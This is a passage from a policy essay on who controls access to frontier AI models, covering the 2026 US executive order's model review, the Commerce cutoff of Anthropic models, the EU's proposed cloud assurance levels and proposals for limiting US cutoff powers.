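The home state can also claim to be the best judge of the danger, because it has the developers and the intelligence agencies that know which flaws foreign governments are exploiting. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Yet some of the best public evidence about Mythos came from a British institute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a White House directive that in its view weakened the Commerce Department's own testing center. A defender of discretion can fairly reply that foreign testers may inform a decision without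 making it, but that is also a reason to give them access to the models.

The argument against advance promises is the hardest to answer. Suppose that in 2025 the United States had guaranteed Germany uninterrupted access to Anthropic's best model. The guarantee would have covered Mythos 5, although its drafters could not have known what that model would be able to do. The guarantee could have excluded dangerous models, but somebody would still have had to decide which models were dangerous, perhaps within days and on secret evidence. Officials in the home state think they should make that decision.

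### The review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns the head start for defenders. It gave civilian and military agencies 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate patches. It also directed officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" obtain defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

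The order then sets up a staged review. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director consults other officials and decides using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, and later to the public.

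Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release, which makes the delay sound more limited than it is. The order caps the government's exclusive period but sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the trusted partners. A customer in Lyon who is not a trusted partner cannot tell from the order when they will get access.

Every step is voluntary, and the section on the review disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves the authority other laws give government departments. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export control law without contradicting the order's wording, although the requirement did contradict the impression the order gave. Four days before the letter, Heath (2026) had objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the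 Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and kept it private. They reviewed it with companies on 4 August, and firms that were not invited were not told what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking and neither requires nor forbids publishing the rest, so the White House chose to withhold the rules on who sees a model and when.

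Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued four federal agencies in September under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it asked for expedited disclosure of the review rules. The government soon produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The government also reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month. By early November, however, the National Cyber Director's office had declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

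The White House does not appear to have published the framework since then. It has announced progress on a separate accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Those terms concern how companies supervise their models and leave open which foreigners may use them.

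### Where foreign customers and governments stand

The executive order does not mention allies or foreign governments, and it does not define "trusted partners", so officials could admit the German government or leave it out. *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026) says the Financial Times reported in July that the framework was meant to clarify who could have access, apparently abroad as well as in the United States. The allies have not said whether the finished version does so. When Axios asked in August whether any foreign government would qualify, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

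Foreign customers have no way to apply and no right to notice. American customers have no enforceable right either, because the order creates none for anyone. But the order mentions American hospitals and banks as candidates for help, and their owners can complain to a member of Congress. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the exclusive American preview as part of a shift of decisions about access out of open politics. The September request that developers withhold new models from British testers suggests that even a close ally has to wait behind American agencies.

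Defenders of the arrangement reasonably point out that allies run much of the same software as Americans, so when the clearinghouse gets a flaw in a common operating system patched, a hospital in Lyon is safer too. A few weeks' delay may do the hospital little harm and spare it an attack. But the argument doesn't apply to software that only the hospital or its ministry uses, because nobody in Washington will be scanning it and the people who could scan it don't have the model.

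### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but the government asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news". A preview began on 26 June, and OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public got the model the next day, according to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, more than three weeks before the framework was complete.

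This is the best example so far of discretion working as its defenders say it should. Officials spoke to the developer before the launch, the restriction lasted 13 days, and no customer lost a model already in use. A hospital in Lyon would have done much better under this procedure than it did with Fable 5.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this a licensing system in practice. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the order to Anthropic, and every later developer will remember that. Conner wrote both this critique and the Lawfare article, so they count as one objection. But Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who shares few of the center's political views, also objected. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic" and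 warned about the treatment of politically unfavoured companies.

The word "licensing" may even overstate how formal the process was. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by some date and appeal against a refusal, whereas OpenAI received only a request and, 12 days later, permission.

Conner's position allows more discretion than the headline suggests. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He would let Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who can check the decision afterwards. Conner imagines officials secretly declaring one American political party a trusted partner and refusing the other. It is more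 plausible that they would do this to a foreign government during a trade dispute, and that government would find it hard to prove.

Secrecy is useful because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA can detect. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. As a partial remedy, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. A screen based on computing power would miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking. Still, these security reasons don't explain why an ally can't know whether it is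 eligible to be a trusted partner.

### Helberg's case for relying on American models

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, makes the economic case for this view in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay on the State Department's Substack page. He attacks what he says is the United Nations' idea that every country needs its own computers, data and models. He pictures forty governments each pledging a national AI champion and then spending billions to copy what the other thirty-nine are doing, in markets too small to support even one. He predicts that American companies will have moved on by the time these governments finish.

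He wants countries to specialise instead. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition he designed, is supposed to combine one partner's computing power with another's minerals and a third's talent. Each country would keep what he calls its "learning loop", the knowledge its companies and institutions gain by using the shared technology. His model is America's experience with 5G. The United States had no national maker of the core radio equipment, so it bought the equipment from trusted allies and built the cloud and software businesses that run on it.

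Helberg is probably right that most countries would waste money trying to reproduce a frontier laboratory. But the 5G comparison doesn't settle whether they can safely depend on one. The United States bought from allies because it trusted them, and it restricted equipment from China's Huawei largely because it distrusted the government Huawei answers to. Helberg does not discuss dangerous models or cutoff orders, and a ministry's learning loop that runs on Fable 5 would stop working if Fable 5 became unavailable.

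The two halves of the view therefore conflict, because Helberg needs partners to believe that American models will still be available next year, while the security officials insist on being free to withdraw them. The administration's reversals on licensing in June made it harder to satisfy both. The episode alarmed foreign governments about relying on American AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals.

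A defender of discretion can answer that a buyer who wants the best model still has to buy an American one, and that a disastrous attack carried out with an American model would reduce sales more than a fortnight's delay would. That is persuasive for a laboratory that needs the newest model, but a hospital summarising patient notes might accept a slightly worse one that nobody can switch off.

### What would count against discretion

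The case for a head start fails if attackers already have the same tools. The claim that the June order bought time would be badly weakened if an independent laboratory confirmed Anthropic's tests of other public models. Open models are a bigger problem, because the framework leaves them out. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Once anyone can download a model that hacks as well as Mythos, restricting the American model mainly hurts its customers.

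The view would also be weaker if defenders did not use the time a restriction gives them. The clearinghouse should be able to count the serious flaws its members fixed while a model was restricted, and tell whether they worked faster than usual. A pattern of similar models getting different treatment depending on the company's or customer's standing with the White House would count more heavily against the view, as would foreign testers finding serious faults in a model that American reviewers had already passed.

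The American government and the companies it reviews hold nearly all of this evidence. Without revealing any tests, officials could publish how many models they have reviewed, how long each restriction lasted and which foreign governments had access.

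## The view that states should own the services they depend on

A host state cannot make American officials publish such figures or keep a model available, but it can decide which companies run the systems of its hospitals and ministries. Some people think the state should choose companies with local owners, because a provider must obey the law of its home state whatever it has promised its customers.

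The events of June support this. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and no customer's contract delayed the shutdown. A European customer with a guarantee of uninterrupted service might have had a claim for damages afterwards, but would still have lost the model that evening. Local staff and offices offer little protection. DeepMind began as a British company and still has its headquarters in London, but since 2014 it has belonged to Google, which takes orders from the American government. On this view, a provider will answer to a different government only if its ownership changes.

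A host state can also require local ownership without anyone's consent. Chavez doubts that the policy will work but concedes that ownership rules are among the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation. European officials have asked for that cooperation. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration and made guaranteed access to American chips and models his main request, but came back with nothing.

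The European Commission presented its own proposals nine days before the June order, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that the order drew more attention to them than any policy paper could have. On 14 June the Commission warned that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. The next day Henna Virkkunen said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged lawmakers to act quickly, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models. Her calls for sovereignty and cooperation are less compatible than she implied. Europe still has to ask American export officials for fair treatment on the most capable models, which it would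 not have to do if it owned everything it needed.

### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposed regulation that would use public purchasing to make Europe less dependent on foreign providers. Three non-European companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission dismisses the sovereign clouds that providers have launched in response to European worries, because they are still subject to foreign law.

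The proposal therefore sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the approach to national schemes, notably SecNumCloud in France. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and in outline they are:

| Level | Location | Staff | Ownership | Software supply chain |
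|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, servers and customer data in the EU, with exceptions if the buyer asks | Outside contractors may give support from abroad, under safeguards | May be foreign, unless the owner's home state demands early reports of software flaws | Current cybersecurity standards |
| 2 | As level 1, and subcontractors too | All in the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | May be foreign, if the provider shows that foreigners cannot read the data, disrupt the service or impose their sanctions | Full list of components, code audits for foreign ones that affect security, and a plan for replacing them |
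| 3 | As level 2 | EU citizens | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's home state | As level 2 |
| 4 | As level 3, and the buyer cannot let sensitive data leave | EU citizens | No foreign control | No foreign control over how components develop |

Besides vetting staff, the citizenship rule addresses a legal problem. American sanctions bind American citizens wherever they work, so an American engineer at a French cloud company could not lawfully help serve a customer under those sanctions. From level 3 upwards, the rule would bar that engineer from working on the service. It would not exclude a colleague with both French and American passports, who is an EU citizen but also a U.S. person.

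From level 2 upwards, a European provider must also stay legally and technically separate from any subsidiary abroad. This requirement might have protected OVH when an Ontario court reached its data in France through its Canadian subsidiary.

Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. An American-owned provider has to show that it has prevented any possibility of a foreign state disrupting the service, and that its owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions, embargoes or equivalent measures that European law doesn't accept. Taken literally, these requirements would exclude every American subsidiary, because no company can stop its own government from giving it orders. An auditor might instead accept strong practical barriers, such as European control of the passwords. The auditor must be independent, but the provider chooses and pays the auditor, so much will depend on how strictly national authorities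 check the results.

### Which public services would need which level

Every public body that buys cloud services for its own use would need at least level 1, which providers can certify for themselves. Governments would have a year after the law enters into force to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order". They would look at sectors such as health and energy as well as defence, policing and border control, and assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4.

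A public hospital in Lyon might keep its canteen accounts on a level 1 service but have to move its patient records to level 3 within 12 months if the French government required it. The European Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels, but it could overrule a government whose choice it thought inadequate. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make these assessments mandatory.

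The levels apply to cloud services, and a chatbot that people use over the internet seems to be one. But the criteria do not mention a model's weights, so it is unclear whether a European company offering an American model at level 4 would have to show that no foreigner controls how the model develops. Under a weaker rule for purchases of innovative AI systems, public bodies would give bidders some credit for using European technology, but that credit must not determine who wins the contract.

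Foreign-owned providers cannot reach level 4, and they can reach level 3 only if the Commission has approved their home state. To be approved, that state must have an adequacy decision, a Commission finding that it protects personal data well enough for data to move there freely from the EU. It must open its market and public contracts to European cloud companies. It must also have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt a service, withhold up-to-date technology or apply sanctions that European law doesn't recognise.

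American sanctions and export control laws authorise these things, but Britain and Japan, two of the countries with which the Commission discussed its plans, have such laws too. The Commission will have to interpret its conditions leniently if it wants to approve anyone.

The proposal is not yet law. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, decide on it as equals, according to the official procedure file, European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Parliament presented a report on the proposal in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). After adoption, public bodies could have up to two years to leave an unsuitable provider, with one year for the assessment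 and one for the move.

Some advocates of European technology think the law would change little. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it, partly because of the public-order test. An activity that fails the test needs only level 1, which a large American provider should be able to meet from a European data centre.

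### The certification dispute and Canada

European governments have spent years arguing about ownership in negotiations over EUCS, a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services. Dauzier (2025), in *Why your AI is only as sovereign as your cloud*, describes two camps. France and Germany count a data centre as sovereign only if foreign authorities have no legal means of access to it. Italy accepts that American and Chinese companies dominate the market and asks only for "trustworthy" services, with safeguards such as encryption and local storage. This disagreement was still holding up the certificate in November 2025.

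The Commission proposes to resume work on the certificate but limit it to technical security, leaving ownership and foreign control to the new levels. That may free the certificate, but it would shift the dispute to the risk assessments, which member states would carry out themselves, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. France could then demand level 3 for work that Italy leaves at level 2, and cloud companies would still face a divided market even though all member states used the same levels.

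Canada is considering a similar course. According to Reiners, it hopes to work with the EU so that both can bargain from a stronger position and look for alternatives to American AI. One difficulty is that the Ontario order against OVH is the kind of foreign legal reach Europe wants to keep out, so the partners would have to decide what their own courts may demand of each other's companies.

### What ownership leaves in foreign hands

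Chavez objects that a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software and models. The European Commission excludes hardware from the criteria at every level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips. Replacing the American software alone would be hard. EPRS cites a study for Parliament which found that American firms dominate almost all the major layers of software.

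Ownership does, however, make a cutoff much slower. A chip already in Frankfurt keeps working after American officials refuse a licence for the next one. The refusal would affect a European owner over several years as its equipment aged, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening. Ownership therefore works well for storage and ordinary computing, but it doesn't protect a European company that resells access to an American model, because its supply would stop the same evening as everyone else's.

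Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He calls the June order a knee-jerk response to a reported flaw and argues that a White House bent on coercing its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive. But losing its model harms a hospital just as much when officials panicked as when they meant to punish its government, and the June order did not require hostile intent towards Europe.

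The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Chavez expects Europe to spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, and the timetable has already slipped. In March, Virkkunen told Parliament that the aim was to triple Europe's data centre capacity by 2030 (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, 2026), but the text published in June allows five to seven years.

Even companies likely to benefit from the proposal want it to have limits. Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms operators, supports the proposal but asks for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements. It also warns that fast-track zones for data centres could favour a few large companies. Supporters can point out that Europe needs more data centres whoever owns them, and that the proposal exempts a public body from the rules if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

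A further exception applies where no recognised service offers a reasonable alternative, which partly answers the objection that local ownership means weaker models. Dauzier says European cloud providers cannot yet match their American and Chinese rivals, and that businesses barred from using those rivals would lose access to the latest AI. Under the exception, a ministry that needed a model as capable as Mythos 5 could buy the American service, because no European company sells one. But the exception would also loosen the rules for the purchases where Europe is most dependent on a foreign supplier. The proposal includes computing power for European frontier projects, which may eventually narrow the gap.

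### Protectionism and the Chinese alternative

American technology companies see the proposal as protectionism. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), a statement from the trade association CCIA, uses the same word the Commission used for the June order. The Commission relies on a clause in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that lets governments restrict purchases to protect public order. That argument is reasonable for defence systems and police records, but weaker for the rule that an approved country must open its own public contracts to European cloud companies, because that rule would do nothing to stop a cutoff.

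Members of the European Parliament say the law should both give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Chavez proposes a fair test for telling these two motives apart. If American services still could not qualify after the US government had given binding assurances, the levels would be industrial policy. Level 4 fails this test by design, because no assurance can qualify a foreign-owned provider. Level 3 might pass, depending on how the Commission uses its power to approve countries.

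Europe could also escape American control by relying on China. Reiners writes that Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi perform about as well as American ones and are much cheaper to run, so they may prove irresistible just as European governments have come to see Chinese technology as a security risk. Even at level 1, the proposal excludes any provider whose home state requires reports of software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, as China does. But a European company could still download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. No foreign official could then switch the model off, though the company would depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

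### What a middle-sized country can afford

The EU can at least contemplate paying for its own frontier models, but Britain probably can't, according to a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They consider it all but impossible to compete directly with American and Chinese spending on talent and infrastructure. They would rather Britain ran frontier models on British computers than tried to build them, and invested in what a country its size can afford, especially skilled people. They also want the government to add loss of access to its national risk register and to negotiate guarantees with other governments that commercial contracts cannot supply.

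Running the models locally is cheaper than building them, but it still depends on American permission. Anthropic would have to send the weights of Mythos 5 to Britain, and American officials have a stronger legal claim to control that transfer than to control a chat session. An open-weight model only partly avoids this problem. The University of Surrey paper cites reports that the United States has considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If the United States persuaded its allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on decisions in Washington.

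Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure buys more protection today than a pound spent on training an advanced model. The AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The argument is weaker against a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but it still holds for the many organisations that have not installed the patches they already have.

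Proponents of state ownership cite satellite navigation as a warning to the United States. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou because they feared the United States might deny them the GPS signal. This shows that states will pay to duplicate a service when they distrust its supplier. Keeping an AI service up to date would cost them more, because a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model falls behind within months and would have to be replaced.

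## The view that the home state should bind itself by agreement

Building a second service because one doesn't trust the supplier is expensive. It might be cheaper for the supplier's government to accept limits on when it can interfere. Chavez makes the fullest case for this. He has held public policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, and these companies would find it easier to sell in Europe if Washington took his advice. His argument still has to be judged on its merits.

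The argument starts from the US government's legal powers to stop a service and to demand data, which a promise from anyone else leaves intact. Microsoft can pledge to fight a suspension order in court, but it has to obey if it loses. A French owner is beyond the reach of some American orders but may still need American chips and models. Chavez would therefore have Europe worry less about escaping American jurisdiction and more about the rules for using it.

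He also thinks allies mostly want access rather than exit, and their leaders' remarks in the days after the June order support him. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the G7 summit at Evian that it was in both sides' interest that people can use the best models safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Even Virkkunen, while demanding technological sovereignty, said Europe "will remain a trusted partner", Xinhua reported.

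Governments that have just lost a service will ask for it back, but this doesn't show what they will want in five years. Bitter (2026) concludes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the other G7 members intend to pursue independence and cooperation at once. Chavez accepts that Europe will build some of its own services whatever Washington offers, but he thinks an American promise could still influence the larger investments, most of which are only plans so far.

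### What Washington would promise

Chavez would limit the promise to allies and trusted partners that keep security commitments of their own. The promise would cover only systems whose failure would harm the public, such as health care, core public services and critical infrastructure. A hospital in Lyon that used an American model for patient notes would qualify, but an advertising agency in the same city would not.

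His rules for cutoffs are listed below, with their likely effect on the order to Anthropic.

| Rule | What Washington would accept | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | It could cut off a partner only for sanctions evasion, diversion to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, theft of model weights or similar acts | Lutnick would have had to say which partners had done any of these |
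| Notice and remedy | It would name the legal authority it was using and give the partner a chance to fix the problem | Allied governments would have heard before the models went off, unless officials declared an emergency |
| Emergency track | It could move faster in narrowly defined emergencies | Officials would probably have used this track |
| Last resort | It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision | Fable 5 might have stayed available in a limited form during the repair |
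| Essential services | Systems that a partner's essential public services rely on would keep running even during a full cutoff | A hospital using Fable 5 would have kept it |
| Narrowest form | If the concern was a model's abilities and not a particular partner, it would justify the breadth of the restriction and tailor it to certain uses or users | The government would have had to defend a ban on every foreigner |

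Existing rules point the other way. Chavez notes that officials can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

The proposal deals fairly well with the strongest argument for discretion, that nobody should guarantee access to a model before knowing what it can do. Chavez would regulate how the US government withdraws access to a model, but he does not guarantee that any particular model will stay on sale. Under his rules, officials could still have restricted Mythos 5 after learning how well it could hack.

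But much depends on how the emergency track would work. Officials apparently believed in June that they faced an urgent threat, and Chavez doesn't say who would check such a belief or how quickly. If the commerce secretary could declare an emergency alone, Anthropic might have received much the same letter at the same hour.

Companies would also have to identify their users, because officials can't restrict particular users if the provider doesn't know who they are. Anthropic didn't know who its users were in June. Providers can fairly easily verify a hospital with a contract, but have more trouble verifying someone with a credit card and an email address.

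These rules also fall short of what many allies were asking for. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that no European bank had access to Mythos at the time of the order. A limit on cutoffs doesn't help a customer that has never had the service. The banks needed a rule about access to new models, which Chavez discusses much less.

For data orders, Chavez wants American investigators to go to the customer first. If the data belonged to a foreign ministry or power company, they would ask that customer directly or go through its government, and the customer could contest the request. Justice Department guidance took a similar approach in 2017, and the CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia show that governments can agree on reciprocal rules. Warning the target would defeat the purpose of surveillance under Section 702,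 so for that surveillance he wants Congress to write into statute the safeguards for foreigners that now rest on an executive order.

He would test these terms in the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department plans to support packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications with diplomacy and finance. Each deal would include Washington's commitments to limit its own powers. It would also require the companies to provide customer-held keys, access logs, continuity plans and a practical way to leave.

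In February Chavez had found that the administration was offering partners neither uninterrupted access nor a right to take their systems elsewhere, although several companies had raised the risk of withdrawal with the Commerce Department. The program is also meant for only a few priority deals. Most European customers buy American services commercially, so the hospital in Lyon would not be covered until Washington extended the terms to all American providers.

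### SWIFT, GPS and the Emirates

Chavez points to earlier occasions when the United States limited itself. In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the Treasury was drawing European payment data from SWIFT. Allied governments forced changes, and Europeans gained oversight of each request, limits on the data and a means of redress. The EU and the United States put these terms into an international agreement in 2010, which gave them a firmer legal form than an American policy statement.

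The US-EU agreement on SWIFT data is a good precedent for data orders but a poor one for cutoffs, because the US Treasury accepted limits on reading the messages but did not promise to keep any bank connected. Europe also had unusual leverage, since SWIFT is a Belgian company and the Treasury needed European cooperation to keep receiving the data. The EU has no comparable leverage over Anthropic.

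GPS is closer to a promise of service. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. It has also pledged to keep the civilian signal available worldwide. The 2000 and 2007 decisions were executive policy, but the second is much harder to reverse than most policies because a president cannot switch on a feature that the satellites lack.

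An AI service that the provider runs remotely has no such safeguard. The nearest equivalent would be a copy of the model on isolated machines in the host state, which would keep working if Washington changed its mind. Access to GPS is also easier to promise, because another receiver puts no extra load on the satellites, whereas every question to a chatbot uses computing power that someone else wants. The GPS assurance did not achieve what Chavez hopes an AI assurance would. Europe was already building Galileo when Washington made its strongest commitment, and it continued to do so.

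Of the three assurances, only the one given to the United Arab Emirates concerns AI. Microsoft made a governance agreement with G42, an Emirati AI company, in 2024, and the American and Emirati governments later set up a partnership with security standards, audits and joint oversight. Most of the partnership's terms are meant to stop American technology from reaching others. In return, the Trump administration has promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they keep to the security terms. Officials called this promise "ironclad" in spring 2026.

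Chavez acknowledges that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs. It covers chips and, by his account, does not cover models. Lutnick's order applied to every destination, so any Emirati customers of Fable 5 lost access within a few months of the "ironclad" remark, apparently without the United States breaking any promise to them.

None of these precedents includes a commitment to keep a cloud or AI service running, and Chavez concedes that such cutoffs are still discretionary. The US government has sometimes softened them. After banning products from Kaspersky, the Russian security company, it let the company send updates to American users for a time, and it licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running. But officials granted both exceptions at their discretion, and later customers would have had no right to the same treatment.

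### What allies asked for and what they received

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. Around the opening dinner, delegates discussed with Lutnick and other American representatives a plan to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he pleaded with the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself and warned that American firms could lose value if they switched off access.

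The leaders agreed on less than Macron had asked for. Bitter lists commitments to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and adopt common standards for assessing AI systems, along with more work for the G7's cyber experts. These could help allied testers, but they don't entitle anyone to access a model. Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks.

Lutnick's first list of approved users, on 26 June, consisted of American institutions. By September the White House was running a "trusted partner" program that gave companies early access to new models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about which companies were in it.

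Before the order, the EU had been negotiating for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Mythos. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that it had gained access. That helps European officials study the present generation of models, but a month later Reiners wrote that the EU still had no guarantee of future access.

The EU sought such an agreement when it joined Pax Silica. Under the coalition's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the range of AI technology. A government would not breach the declaration if it tried and failed to provide access, or if it decided that a partner was no longer trusted.

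The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf in late June, while the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still in force. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), mentions secure supply chains and new business for European companies but not access to models. According to Reiners, France had held up membership until it received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips, for instance by restricting the Dutch company ASML's sales of chipmaking machines. Viola asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get even an informal guarantee.

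A State Department representative saw no conflict between the coalition and the June order, telling The National (2026) that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That may be true for the United States, but its partners want to know what happens to their own supply when US officials decide a technology needs protecting.

Agreements since October have not settled this either. The Trump administration dropped its request that developers withhold new models from British testers, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but the administration could make the request again. In November nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which covers testing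 and incident reporting. The United States did not sign the declaration, which does not guarantee access.

On 15 November the United States and nine Pax Silica partners, including Britain, Japan and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, and proposed five working groups. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they also stressed "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how it will be implemented.

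The Financial Times expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

Under Chavez's bargain, partners would protect American technology and Washington would limit its power to withhold it. Pax Silica has made some progress on the partners' side but has produced little from Washington beyond the word "endeavor" and a general reference to access.

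### Reiners's case for a guarantee

Reiners thinks Washington should offer more, even though he considers Europe's fear of a coercive cutoff overblown. Justified or not, the fear does damage because it encourages Europe to look for other suppliers just when the United States needs European help to break China's hold on critical minerals. He points out that the administration accepted similar reasoning about a rival in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China on the theory that strict controls would only hand the market to Huawei.

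If Reiners is right that the White House has better ways to coerce its allies, it would give up very little by promising not to use AI models for that purpose. But such a promise would not have prevented the June order, which by his own account was not an attempt at coercion. To be useful to a hospital, a guarantee has to bind officials who act in good faith on alarming news, and the freedom to act in those cases is what officials most want to keep. Chavez's rules are better suited to providing such a guarantee because they apply whatever the motive.

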